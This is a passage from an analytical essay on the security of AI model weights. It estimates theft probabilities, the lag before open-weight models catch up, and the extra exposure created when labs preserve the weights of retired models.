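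The hardest case is a model with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The theft of such a model remains dangerous until the same ability is freely available elsewhere or society has defences against it.

A model's overall score is a poor guide to when open models will match it, because they catch up faster in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, compared with four months on the general index. This difference shows that the average can mislead, though we can't infer the lag for biological weapons from a furniture test.

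If open models reach the dangerous ability within a few months, preventing a theft only delays the danger. The delay could still be valuable if governments use it to prepare. If open developers deliberately leave the ability out, or laws stop them from releasing it, the exposure window could last for years. The 63% chance of theft over five years would then be more relevant than the 2.7% chance over seven weeks.

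Labs may also keep weights long after they stop using them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, partly because it thinks retiring models could pose risks to AI safety and to the models' welfare. This adds years in which someone could steal the weights, though mostly after they have lost their commercial value.

Suppose the lab retires a model after a year and moves its weights to offline storage, where the annual rate of theft is 0.02. Over the next 20 years, there is a 33% chance that someone steals them. If the value halves every four months, the expected loss after retirement is about 0.1% of what the model was worth when new. If a fifth of the original value is permanent, the expected loss is almost 7%.

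An old model could also help a thief understand its successors. RAND notes that someone with the weights might be able to work out the model's design, which would matter most if the lab still used a similar one. A lab can easily reduce the risk by keeping a retired model's weights offline and storing the decryption key elsewhere, because nobody needs fast access to them. This would be impossible for a model that serves millions of users.
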